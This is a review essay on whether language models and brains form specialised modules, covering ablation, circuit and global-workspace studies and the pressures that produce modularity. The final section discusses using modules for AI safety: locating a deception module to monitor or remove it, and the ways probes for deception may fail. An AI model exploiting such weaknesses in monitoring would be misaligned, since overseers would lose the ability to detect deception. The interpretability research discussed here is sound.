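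These controls compare only the prompts, not the answers. Every arithmetic problem has a number as its answer, so a neuron could serve all nine arithmetic tasks just by helping the model choose between numbers. One could test this by having the model answer arithmetic problems with "yes" or "no" and checking whether it still uses the same neurons.

### Studies with less clear results

Earlier searches for specialised units borrowed a method from brain imaging. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, much as neuroscientists do to find a person's language network. They selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences and set them to zero. This severely damaged the language abilities of all ten models they ablated, while removing random units had little effect. One model continued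 "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but could still finish the sentence when random units were removed instead.

The same approach worked less well for reasoning. The researchers looked for a counterpart of the multiple demand network by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for a counterpart of the social reasoning network by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three models showed specialisation in the first search and four in the second. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated both searches in 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the selected units reduced performance no more than removing random ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the units with the lowest activity reduced performance the most, and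 the "mathematical" units mattered more for social tasks than the "social" units did.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the result for language. Some units in these models have activity up to 20 times as large as that of others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to select these units, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model whatever their function. This objection applies less to Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and mainly replaced their activity with activity the model had itself produced.

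Another difficulty, according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, is that a language model receives every question as text. A model that can no longer understand sentences will therefore fail at arithmetic too, unlike many people with damage to the language network. Han and colleagues' language neurons had almost no effect on the reasoning tasks, probably because their method picks out neurons for particular distinctions, such as singular and plural, rather than those a model needs to read a sentence at all. A finer measure of the damage would also help. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parameters to zero and compare the effects with the symptoms of aphasia, the language impairments that brain damage can cause.

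Hanna and colleagues used a stricter definition of which parts of a model perform a task. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that could do at least 85 per cent as well as the whole model when all other connections carried activity from a different input. Five of the ten tasks tested knowledge of language itself, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The rest used language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box.

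The circuits did not form two clear groups. The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two language-knowledge tasks and 0.11 when one of the two tasks was of the other kind. Every circuit included the feedforward network of every layer, though not all of its connections. The groups were easier to see when the researchers tested one task's circuit on another task. On a scale where 1 equals the full model's performance, the median score was 0.11 between language-knowledge tasks and 0.14 between tasks of the other kind, but only 0.01 and 0.05 across the two kinds. Even so, most circuits were nearly useless for any task but their own.

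These results are closer to Han and colleagues' than they seem. A circuit that can do a whole task has to include general-purpose components, most of which can be left out of a selection of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5 per cent, overlap within domains was 1.4 times the overlap across them, close to the ratio of 0.15 to 0.11. The comparison is rough because one study counted neurons and the other counted connections. Hanna and colleagues also put several kinds of reasoning into one category, so they could not have found separate groups for physical and formal reasoning.

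The strongest evidence against specialised neurons comes from tests on academic subjects. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, measured the average activity of 939,008 neurons in three models as the models processed questions in four subject areas, including quantitative subjects, biomedicine and the humanities. They counted a neuron as selective if one area accounted for more than 60 per cent of its activity summed over all four areas. No neuron met this threshold, although a simple readout could identify the subject from the models' activity with more than 85 per cent accuracy.

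The threshold is demanding, since a neuron has to be 4.5 times as active for one subject as for the average of the other three. But between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons met the same threshold when the researchers compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Ablating the 2 per cent of neurons most selective for each language or for code greatly impaired the model's predictions for that kind of text and hardly affected its predictions for the other kinds.

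Armstrong and colleagues argue that specialised neurons form only where the kinds of training data already use different tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, whereas biology and physics questions use much of the same English. Han and colleagues' results are a problem for this explanation, because their physical and social tasks were both in English but relied on partly different neurons. However, the two studies measured different things. A neuron might respond equally to physical and social questions but affect the relative probability of "floats" and "sinks" and not that of "proud" and "ashamed". Attribution patching could detect such a neuron, but Armstrong and colleagues' measure of average activity would not.

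The studies agree that code and mathematics rely on some of the same neurons. Ablating the neurons selective for code reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than ablating random neurons, even though the problems were in English. Han and colleagues found that code and arithmetic use many of the same neurons, as they use the same network in the human brain.

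Other researchers have looked for modules without naming the abilities in advance. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that divides the neurons of Qwen2.5 models into groups, so that neurons in the same group are active together and different groups have different functions. The modules covered a range of functions and were arranged in an orderly way within the models. Because the algorithm rewards separation, finding distinct modules is weak evidence by itself that the models work in separate parts.

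*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* gives a reason for caution about such groups, because skills from one cognitive category, such as memory or social cognition, did not cluster together in the communities it found in Llama 2. When only the components linked to a particular set of skills were trained, their weights changed more than those of random components, but accuracy was not clearly better. Training the whole model worked best. The researchers compare this weak localisation to that in the brains of birds and small mammals.

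This study examined large components, which could hide specialisation among single neurons. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with language neurons also concentrated in the early layers. A method that treats a large part of a layer as one node would therefore register a mixture of skills, as a voxel does in a brain scan.

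### Why syntax and meaning do not separate by unit

Han and colleagues report specialised neurons, whereas Saha and colleagues find that single units separate syntax from meaning poorly. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the two groups measured.

These studies examined functions of different breadth. Han and colleagues treated syntax and word meaning as one domain, whose eight tasks included subject–verb agreement and naming categories ("sapphires and other gems"). Their result concerns the boundary between language and reasoning, so it would hold even if every language neuron served both syntax and meaning. Brain scans of the human language network show a similar pattern.

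Language models may have units specialised for syntactic agreement, even if they have none for syntax as a whole. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located the units in seven models that respond most to each of 67 features of English syntax. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and a plural noun, used overlapping units, and removing the units impaired performance.

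The two groups also differed in how many neurons they counted. Han and colleagues counted only 0.1 per cent of the neurons for any one task, and the separation shrank when they included more. Saha and colleagues' permutation had to divide a whole layer into two blocks that together captured syntax and meaning. A few highly specialised neurons could stand out in the first analysis but make little difference in the second.

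The most important difference may be where in the network they looked. Han and colleagues examined neurons inside the feedforward networks, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Saha and colleagues used the output of a whole layer, which adds together the contributions of many neurons and attention heads. Suppose one neuron responds only to syntax and another only to meaning. The first adds its activity to two output units, and the second adds to one of them and subtracts from the other. One output unit then carries the sum of the two signals and the other carries their difference, as in the example of colour and shape. Both neurons are specialised, but only a rotation of the output separates the two signals, which is the pattern Saha and colleagues found.

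This would also help explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues had mixed results for reasoning, since they too looked for specialised units in layer outputs. Jamaa and colleagues suggest examining activity inside the layers for the same reason.

Averaging may have further obscured the units' specialisation. Saha and colleagues averaged activity over all the tokens in a sentence, so a unit with an activity of 10 on one token and 0 on nineteen others would get a value of 0.5. Han and colleagues measured activity at a single position, just before the answer. They also used models at least 16 times as large as Saha and colleagues' largest language model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

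The two studies alone do not show which of these differences matters most. An experiment could settle this by applying both methods to the same model, with syntax and meaning as separate domains, and comparing the neurons inside each layer with the layer's output. If specialised neurons appeared inside the layers but not in the output, the two studies would have measured the same organisation at different points in the network.

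### What connects the specialised parts

Many problems require several abilities at once. To predict the end of a detective story, a model may have to work out where a bullet came from, who had a motive and which suspects the evidence excludes. Specialised groups of neurons would help little with this unless they could exchange results.

One theory of how the brain does this, the global workspace, holds that most processing is automatic and inaccessible, but a small amount of information becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of someone reading, who does not notice their brain controlling their posture and breathing but can describe and change a plan about where to go shopping.

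MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarises how Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in a language model. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, one for each input-output pair.) This identifies the concepts the model is ready to express in words at a given moment, even if it never does. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

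Goltsev (2026) writes in *The Model's Inner Stage* that the J-space carries intermediate reasoning steps that the model does not write down, and that many later computations use its contents. Removing it severely impaired flexible reasoning but left the model able to write fluently. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate it in a band of intermediate layers and see several close similarities to the human global workspace. Both have long worked on global workspace theory in neuroscience, though they consulted one of the Anthropic researchers on their commentary and wrote it while the study was still changing.

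Some of the similarity comes from the method. The lens selects activity by its effect on the model's words, so the model should be able to report what is in the J-space. The effect of removing the J-space is more informative, because nothing in its definition requires flexible reasoning to depend on it. But flexible reasoning is harder than fluent writing, so any serious disturbance might affect it first. A double dissociation would need another ablation that impairs fluent writing but not flexible reasoning. The rubber-band example comes close, but it is one question in a different model.

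If the finding holds, the J-space is a functional part of the model that serves many tasks rather than one. It could be where the neurons for physical, social and formal reasoning exchange results, since those neurons are also most common in the middle and late layers. Researchers could test this by applying the Jacobian lens to one of Han and colleagues' models. If the idea is right, removing the J-space should slightly reduce performance on problems that need only one kind of reasoning, and reduce it much more on problems that combine several.

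## Why modules form in brains and in trained networks

Showing that modules are useful does not fully explain why they form. Tohoku University's *Why Are the Brain's Nerve Cells Organized into Modules?* describes how researchers grew cortical neurons on patterned glass so that they formed several connected groups. Cultures with poorly separated groups responded to every flash of light in an overly synchronised way, while well-separated groups could respond locally. This benefit does not explain why neurons form groups without patterned glass. An explanation also needs a process, such as evolution, growth or learning, that favours modular networks over the many others that could do the same task.

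### The cost of connections

Nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, and longer fibres do more of all three. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated evolution in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* to test whether these drawbacks alone could produce modules. Their networks had eight inputs, like the pixels of a very simple retina, and had to decide whether certain patterns were present on both the left and right sides. Fitter networks left more offspring, whose connections were changed at random. In one condition, fitness depended only on accuracy. In the other, the summed squared length of a network's connections also counted against it, but only a quarter of the time.

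After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 with the wiring penalty and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network into two groups separated the left and right inputs in 56 per cent of runs with the penalty and in none without it. The penalty also raised accuracy in the typical run from 98 to 100 per cent. When the researchers changed the task from "both sides" to "either side", the networks evolved with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, against 65 for the others.

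Accuracy alone did not produce modules because many non-modular networks also solve the task perfectly. Among the perfect networks, however, those with the lowest connection cost are modular. Part of the effect does not depend on the task, since this cost also raised Q, though less, on a problem that required information from all eight pixels at once. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016) that a connection cost also leads to modules within modules, which did not evolve without it even when the task had that structure.

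Ordinary artificial networks have no such cost, because their units have no positions. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, changes nothing about what the network computes or how well it scores. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suspect that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, places every unit in a space and adds the length of the connections to the loss:

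L = L_task + λ Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between units i and j, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and λ sets the importance of short wiring. (The full version also penalises biases.) A weight that spans a distance of 4 is penalised four times as much as the same weight over a distance of 1. Gradient descent can shrink long connections, but it easily gets stuck when a useful unit is in the wrong place, because gradually moving its function to another unit would harm performance along the way. The method therefore tries swapping important units with others in their layer at regular intervals, and keeps the swaps that shorten the wiring most.

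A network that learned two formulas with no inputs in common split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula, and its error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On another formula the error grew about tenfold but stayed small, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. The method does not always produce parts with separate tasks. A network that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 formed three groups that all worked on the same problem, and it combined their results somewhat like votes. Removing any one group cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent.

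In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks trained on Yang's 20 tasks. They arranged 400 units in a square grid, and about 100 of them remained important after training. Units with similar roles lay closer together than in nearly all of 10,000 copies with shuffled positions. In networks trained with an ordinary L1 penalty or no penalty, such units were no closer together than in shuffled copies. Yang's networks had formed functional groups without a wiring cost, so here the cost mainly gathered each group in one place. A wiring cost is a plausible cause of the brain's specialised regions, but it affects artificial networks only if someone adds it.

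### Goals that change

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when the problems in an environment keep changing but share the same subproblems. For example, a task might change from detecting a pattern on both sides of an image to detecting one on either side. A network with separate detectors for left and right needs to change only its last step, while a network without them may need rewiring throughout. In their simulations, networks evolved modules when the goal kept switching between such problems, but not when it stayed fixed.

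*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later gave a mathematical account. A much simpler example shows how variety can rule out mixed solutions. Suppose an output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and should equal x₁. If the environment always supplies x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, any weights that add up to 1 will work, and the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is the mixed one, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. If the environment sometimes supplies x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 instead, the weights must also satisfy w₁ − w₂ = 1. The only solution to both equations is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the output must ignore the second input.

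*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that changing goals produce modularity only at certain rates of change, and not in some types of network, and that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way. Clune and colleagues obtained about as much modularity from a wiring cost in a constant environment as from goals that changed at the most effective rate, and more by combining the two.

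Standard training does not switch goals as these simulations did, but a network that learns many tasks with shared parts is trained on similarly varied goals at once. Yang's networks were trained this way, and they formed groups of units that served several tasks.

### The cost of activity

Firing also uses energy, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when these two facts make it cheapest to give each quantity its own neurons. Take two uncorrelated quantities, s₁ and s₂, that each vary between −1 and 1 with an average of 0. A neuron that carries only s₁ needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero, and so does a neuron that carries only s₂. A mixed neuron has the activity s₁ + s₂ + b, where b is its baseline. If energy is the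 average squared activity, the variances contribute the same amount in both cases, so only the squared baselines matter:

- Two separate neurons cost 1² + 1² = 2.
- If s₁ and s₂ sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, which costs 4.
- If s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1.2, a baseline of 1.2 is enough, which costs 1.44.

Mixing is therefore more efficient only in the last case. Separation can be more efficient even when the quantities are not statistically independent, as long as their extreme values occur in every combination. Dorrell and colleagues proved this for linear networks that must preserve their inputs perfectly, and showed that removing a single data point can change the best solution from separate to mixed neurons. If a network is allowed small errors, it can ignore very rare combinations.

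More realistic networks showed the same pattern. One was trained on images with a single lit pixel to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. Some hidden units came to represent the region and others the position, but only when the researchers kept activity from going negative and penalised large activities and weights. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data made individual units represent both. Other changes that made region and position just as dependent on each other, but kept the extreme combinations, had much less effect.

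The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells gave different results. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In one experiment the grids warped towards rewards, so the cells mixed information about place and reward. In the other the grids rotated but remained purely spatial. Places and rewards were correlated in both experiments, but the first kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day, which ruled out some combinations of place and reward, while the second included periods with randomly placed rewards. In a simulation, a recurrent network kept separate units for position and reward unless every room had fixed reward sites.

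This is another reason for mixed selectivity in the cortex, besides the flexibility that helps with XOR problems. Some apparent mixing may come from a mistake in the analysis. If an animal tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and the experimenter knows about only two, a neuron that responds only to the third will seem to respond to both of the others.

### Noise that grows with activity

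Neurons are also noisy, and many are noisier when they fire faster. In a Poisson process, a common model of firing, the variance of the spike count equals its average. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. They added noise with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is a unit's activity. The connections separated into four groups, one for each function, with α = 1 (Poisson-like noise) or α = 2, but not with α = 0, which makes the noise the same size at every activity level.

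For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an average of

ΔL = σ² Σᵢ |hᵢ|^α Σⱼ wⱼᵢ²

to the loss, where σ is the strength of the noise and wⱼᵢ is the weight from hidden unit i to output j. With α = 0, this is just a penalty on squared weights, the same as the "weight decay" used in ordinary training. Such a penalty is indifferent to mixing. Suppose two hidden units carry *a* and *b* separately, each with one outgoing weight of 1. The squares of the weights add up to 2. If the units instead carry the sum and difference of *a* and *b*, each divided by √2, recovering the signals takes four weights of size 0.71, and their squares also add up to 2.

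With α = 1, the weights count in proportion to activity. If *a* and *b* average 0 and take every combination of values between −1 and 1, and activity cannot be negative, separate units need baselines of 1 and mixed units need baselines of 1.41. The average penalty is then 2σ² for the separate code and 2.83σ² for the mixed one. The mixed code's penalty is larger because its baselines are higher, as in the energy argument. A linear network without biases, whose units can have negative activity, did not form groups even with α = 2.

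More noise gave clearer groups but less accurate outputs. Qian and colleagues could avoid some of this loss of accuracy by using the formula as a penalty instead of adding noise, but the amount of data needed for separation still grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. The penalty worked better with ReLU than with tanh or sigmoid functions, which level off. This may help explain why Yang's networks with rectified tanh units formed so few clusters.

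Dropout may work in a similar way, because silencing a unit removes more signal when the unit is very active. That could be one reason dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. Another may be that dropout produces near-copies of units, as Lange and colleagues suspected.

### Modules from smooth gradients

None of these causes explains how growing tissue would form modules. Grid cells are a good test case because they form clearly distinct modules. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* reports at least four, arranged along the length of this part of the cortex. Cells in the same module have roughly the same spacing between the places where they fire, and this spacing jumps from one module to the next. Yet the properties of the cells and their connections seem to change smoothly along the same axis.

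In *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025) simulated a sheet of neurons in which each cell affects only its neighbours. When the width of these interactions increased gradually along the sheet, the spacing of the grids increased gradually too, and no modules formed. The researchers then added a second local interaction, slightly wider than the first, whose width was the same everywhere. The sheet divided into a few modules, each much larger than the reach of either interaction.

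They call the mechanism peak selection. Suppose the fixed interaction favours spacings of 30, 40 and 60 centimetres, while the graded one alone would produce a smooth increase from 30 to 60. Each part of the sheet settles at the favoured spacing that best suits its local conditions, so the spacing stays at 30 for a stretch, then jumps to 40 and later to 60. The ratios between neighbouring modules are then 4:3 and 3:2. The model predicts ratios like these, between adjacent whole numbers, and fits the measured ratios better than earlier models do.

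When the simulated animal moved, the activity patterns in different functional modules shifted independently, although the connections were as continuous across the borders as within the modules. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* reports a further prediction that perhaps no gene or cell property changes abruptly at the borders either. A gene whose activity did so at every border would count against the model.

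Modules can also form from a gradient without peak selection. Urdapilleta, Si and Treves (2017), in *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells*, had already obtained them from interacting units whose time constants varied smoothly. Real grid modules are less uniform than the models suggest. Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules*, found that grid properties vary among cells of the same module. The gradient explanation applies to tissue but not to standard artificial networks, whose units have no neighbours and no such gradient.

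### Uneven inputs

Some groups form without selection, growth or learning. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, found groups of units with correlated activity in networks that had not yet been trained. Random input weights are uneven, so some units receive more from one input and others more from another. The activity of units that share a dominant input rises and falls together. When the researchers fed noise into a network, the similarity of two units' input weights predicted the correlation of their input-driven activity almost perfectly (r = 0.99). After a network was trained on a decision task, the connections between its units had altered the correlations, but grouping the units by input weights still gave a Q of 0.33 for those correlations, far above chance.

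These groups also affected the network's behaviour. Its task was to decide which of two noisy stimuli was stronger on average. Cutting one group's connections to the output reduced accuracy to nearly zero when the first stimulus was stronger and left the other trials unaffected. Cutting another group's connections did the reverse. This is weaker than a double dissociation between tasks, because a network that has lost its evidence for one answer will give the other. The result shows that the groups carry different evidence, but does not establish that they perform different computations.

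Uneven inputs could shape the cortex in the same way. Tanner and colleagues found that, in mice and people, the groups that correlated regions form are related to how similar the regions' connections are from the thalamus, a deep structure that relays signals to the cortex. A little genetic information about those connections might therefore be enough to set up cortical specialisation.

### When separate wiring leads to separate jobs

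Wiring costs and uneven inputs can separate groups of neurons, but the groups do not necessarily take on different jobs. Béna and Goodman examined this step by building the separation in by hand. Their networks had two groups of recurrent units, fully connected inside, with a fraction p of the possible connections between them. This gives

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Each group received a different handwritten digit as input. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The efficient solution is for each group to recognise its own digit and send the other group only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

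The researchers measured specialisation in three ways: how well a new readout could identify each digit from each group's activity, how much ablating a group harmed recognition of each digit, and how strongly a group's activity depended on each digit. An earlier version of the study turned such results into a score by taking the difference between a group's results for its own digit and the other digit, then dividing it by their sum. If a readout identified a group's own digit 90 per cent of the time and the other digit 30 per cent of the time, the group would score (90 − 30)/(90 + 30), or 0.5.

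All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5). This may be because, according to the formula for Q, groups of 25 units can still have about 69 connections in each direction at a Q of 0.4, many more than one bit requires. In the earlier version, which used groups of 100 units, specialisation on two of three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49 and fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections between the groups were present.

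The groups specialised when connections or units were scarce. When each group received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on having few connections between the groups. When both groups received both digits, it depended mainly on their size, and they began to specialise once neither had enough units to recognise both digits. A narrow layer of five units before the output also encouraged specialisation.

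Specialisation also depended on the inputs. When the two digits were often the same, the groups did not specialise, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. Letters from two separate sets led to more specialisation than digits from the same set, presumably because learning to recognise one set of letters helps less with recognising the other.

Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. It dropped as soon as well-connected groups began to communicate, and with noisy images it kept falling as they exchanged more information. A group that had not yet received its own digit temporarily specialised in the other one. The same neurons could therefore look specialised or mixed depending on when an experimenter recorded them.

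These networks are tiny. Béna and Goodman also tested only two groups, so their measures would have missed specialised units scattered across both. But the result makes limited resources a more convincing cause of specialisation than separate wiring alone.

### Interference between tasks

Language models pay no metabolic cost for their connections or activity, so their specialised neurons need a different explanation. The usual proposal is interference: learning one task changes weights that another task needs. Suppose a readout with weights **w** produces the output **w**·**h** from the activity **h**. If its error on task A is e, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηe**h**_A, and so changes the output on task B by

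−ηe (**h**_A · **h**_B)

The change is zero if the two patterns of activity are perpendicular, which is possible even when both tasks use the same units. For example, with the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), adding 0.1 to both weights raises the first output by 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. Avoiding interference therefore favours separate subspaces but does not by itself require separate units. If two tasks need the same weight change, overlap helps, which fits the finding that code and mathematics share neurons.

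The best measurements come from small recurrent networks. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made every unit either excitatory or inhibitory, as most biological neurons are, and training determined which. On 20 cognitive tasks, these networks were as accurate as ordinary ones and had more modular connections. When they learned four tasks one after another, the weight changes for opposite tasks, such as choosing the stronger or the weaker stimulus, were nearly perpendicular, and the networks forgot less. These results link modular connections with reduced interference, but do not show that interference created the modules, because the researchers had imposed the excitatory-inhibitory rule.

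This explanation is still largely untested for language models. Han and colleagues studied finished models, so they could not observe what happened during training. Researchers could test it by saving copies of a model as it learns and checking whether the neurons for two abilities separate fastest when the abilities call for conflicting weight changes.

### What ordinary training lacks

Brains are subject to all of these pressures. Ordinary training leaves out the pressure to limit wiring and energy use, noise that grows with activity, and the gradients of growing tissue. It often includes weight decay, but that does not discourage mixing. The remaining pressures are interference, uneven inputs and the variety of the training data, and none of these directly favors having few connections between groups of units. Trained networks should therefore have only weak structural modularity, as Filan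 and colleagues found.

Separate subspaces should be more common than specialised units, because they are enough to prevent interference. Specialised units should appear mainly where something makes individual units matter, such as an activation function that acts on each one separately. Language models fit this expectation. Their feedforward parts contain specialised neurons, while syntax and meaning in the layers' outputs can be separated only after a rotation. The form of the input also matters. Johnston and Fusi obtained specialised groups from low-dimensional input without any anatomical constraint.

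The extra pressures on brains do not always favour specialised neurons. Saving energy favours neurons that mix variables when some combinations of extreme values never occur, so the many cortical areas without clear groups are consistent with the theory. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a language model, one with a penalty on activity or noise that grows with activity. If these pressures matter as much in language models as they seem to in small networks, abilities that occupy separate subspaces in the ordinary copy should occupy separate units in the other.

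## Whether modules make a network transparent

AI safety researchers are interested in modules mainly because a network with separate parts might be easier to inspect and correct. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this case in a 2021 essay about modules that emerge during training, rather than those designers create by combining separate networks. Neuroscientists have matched many skills to regions of the brain. Ngo accepts that knowing where a skill is located often reveals little about how it works, but points out that it makes further research much easier. For some safety purposes, the location alone might be enough. If researchers could find the module responsible for deception, they could monitor its activity, or set its weights to zero and retrain the rest of the network to recover any useful abilities it had lost. Ngo also suggests training a model to misbehave in limited ways, so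 that it forms a module for misbehaviour that researchers can then remove, but he calls this highly speculative.

The argument depends on four premises:

- Trained networks contain modules.
- Researchers can find them.
- Each module has a function that people can state.
- The module performs that function by itself and in all conditions.

If all four premises are true, people can inspect a network part by part, watch the parts that worry them and remove those parts cleanly. The evidence that networks contain modules is fairly good. Some small recurrent networks have groups of units or subspaces that doubly dissociate, and language models have small sets of neurons that matter much more in one domain than in others. The other three premises are harder to defend.

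### Finding modules

Modules in trained networks are hard to find by looking at the connections between units, which is how Ngo expected researchers to find them, much as neuroscientists do with brains. The connections form only weakly separated groups, and the clearest modules are often subspaces that don't line up with units. To find a subspace, Saha and colleagues had to name two tasks or properties in advance and train a map on labelled examples of both. Researchers can't search this way for abilities they haven't thought of, which may well include dangerous ones.

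This kind of search starts with a role and looks for the components that fill it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from reverse engineering, which starts with the components and tries to work out what each one does. The usual tool for the first approach is a probe, a simple readout trained to detect a concept in the network's activity. Probes find correlations, so a probe for deception might instead detect topics that people often lie about.

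A direction may also have no single function. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. The same vector steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one.

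This is possible because the later layers are not linear. Suppose one group of units responds only when activity along a direction is between 1 and 3, and another only when it is between 4 and 6. Adding 2 along that direction triggers the first group, while adding 5 triggers the second. Hewitt's experiment shows that an experimenter who tests a direction at one strength can miss what it does at another. But Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, so models may not normally use directions this way.

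### Superposition

Researchers could avoid searching for subspaces if they could describe what single neurons do. For several years most believed such descriptions were impossible. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". One neuron in the small language model it studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

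The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. For example, two neurons might represent three concepts along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The sum-and-difference code for colour and shape was simpler, because two neurons carried only two signals and a rotation separated them perfectly.

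If only the first concept is present, the activity is (1, 0). Reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values leaves the correct answer. If the first two concepts are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both are still detected, but at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0). The code therefore works well only if concepts rarely occur together. This is plausible for language, since few sentences concern both Korean grammar and web requests.

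Superposition makes it impossible to remove one concept without affecting others. Subtracting everything along the first concept's direction would reduce the reading for the second concept from 1 to 0.75 when the second occurs alone. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the effect on any one concept could be much smaller, but many concepts would be affected.

Researchers responded by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the first. It converts the activity **x** into a longer list of features,

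**f** = ReLU(W(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

where the matrix W and the vectors **b** and **c** are learned. It then reconstructs **x** by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features at a time. Anthropic used this method to turn 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were easier to understand. But the reconstruction is never exact, and one concept may split into several features, so people who study the features are studying an approximation of the network.

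### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". They scored each neuron in much the same way as attribution patching does, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, and fixed everything else at its average activity. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

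F = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb. If m is 4.8 with only the circuit intact, 1 with nothing intact and 5 with the full model, the faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. A good circuit should also be complete, which means that ablating it should remove nearly all of the preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. Circuits made of the feedforward networks' outputs, rather than the neurons inside them, had to be about 100 times as large. This supports the idea that Han and colleagues found specialised neurons, and Saha and colleagues did not, partly because the two groups measured activity at different points in the network.

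Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. But changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer, and the 23 neurons, chosen because they made sense to the researchers, do not fully account for the computation.

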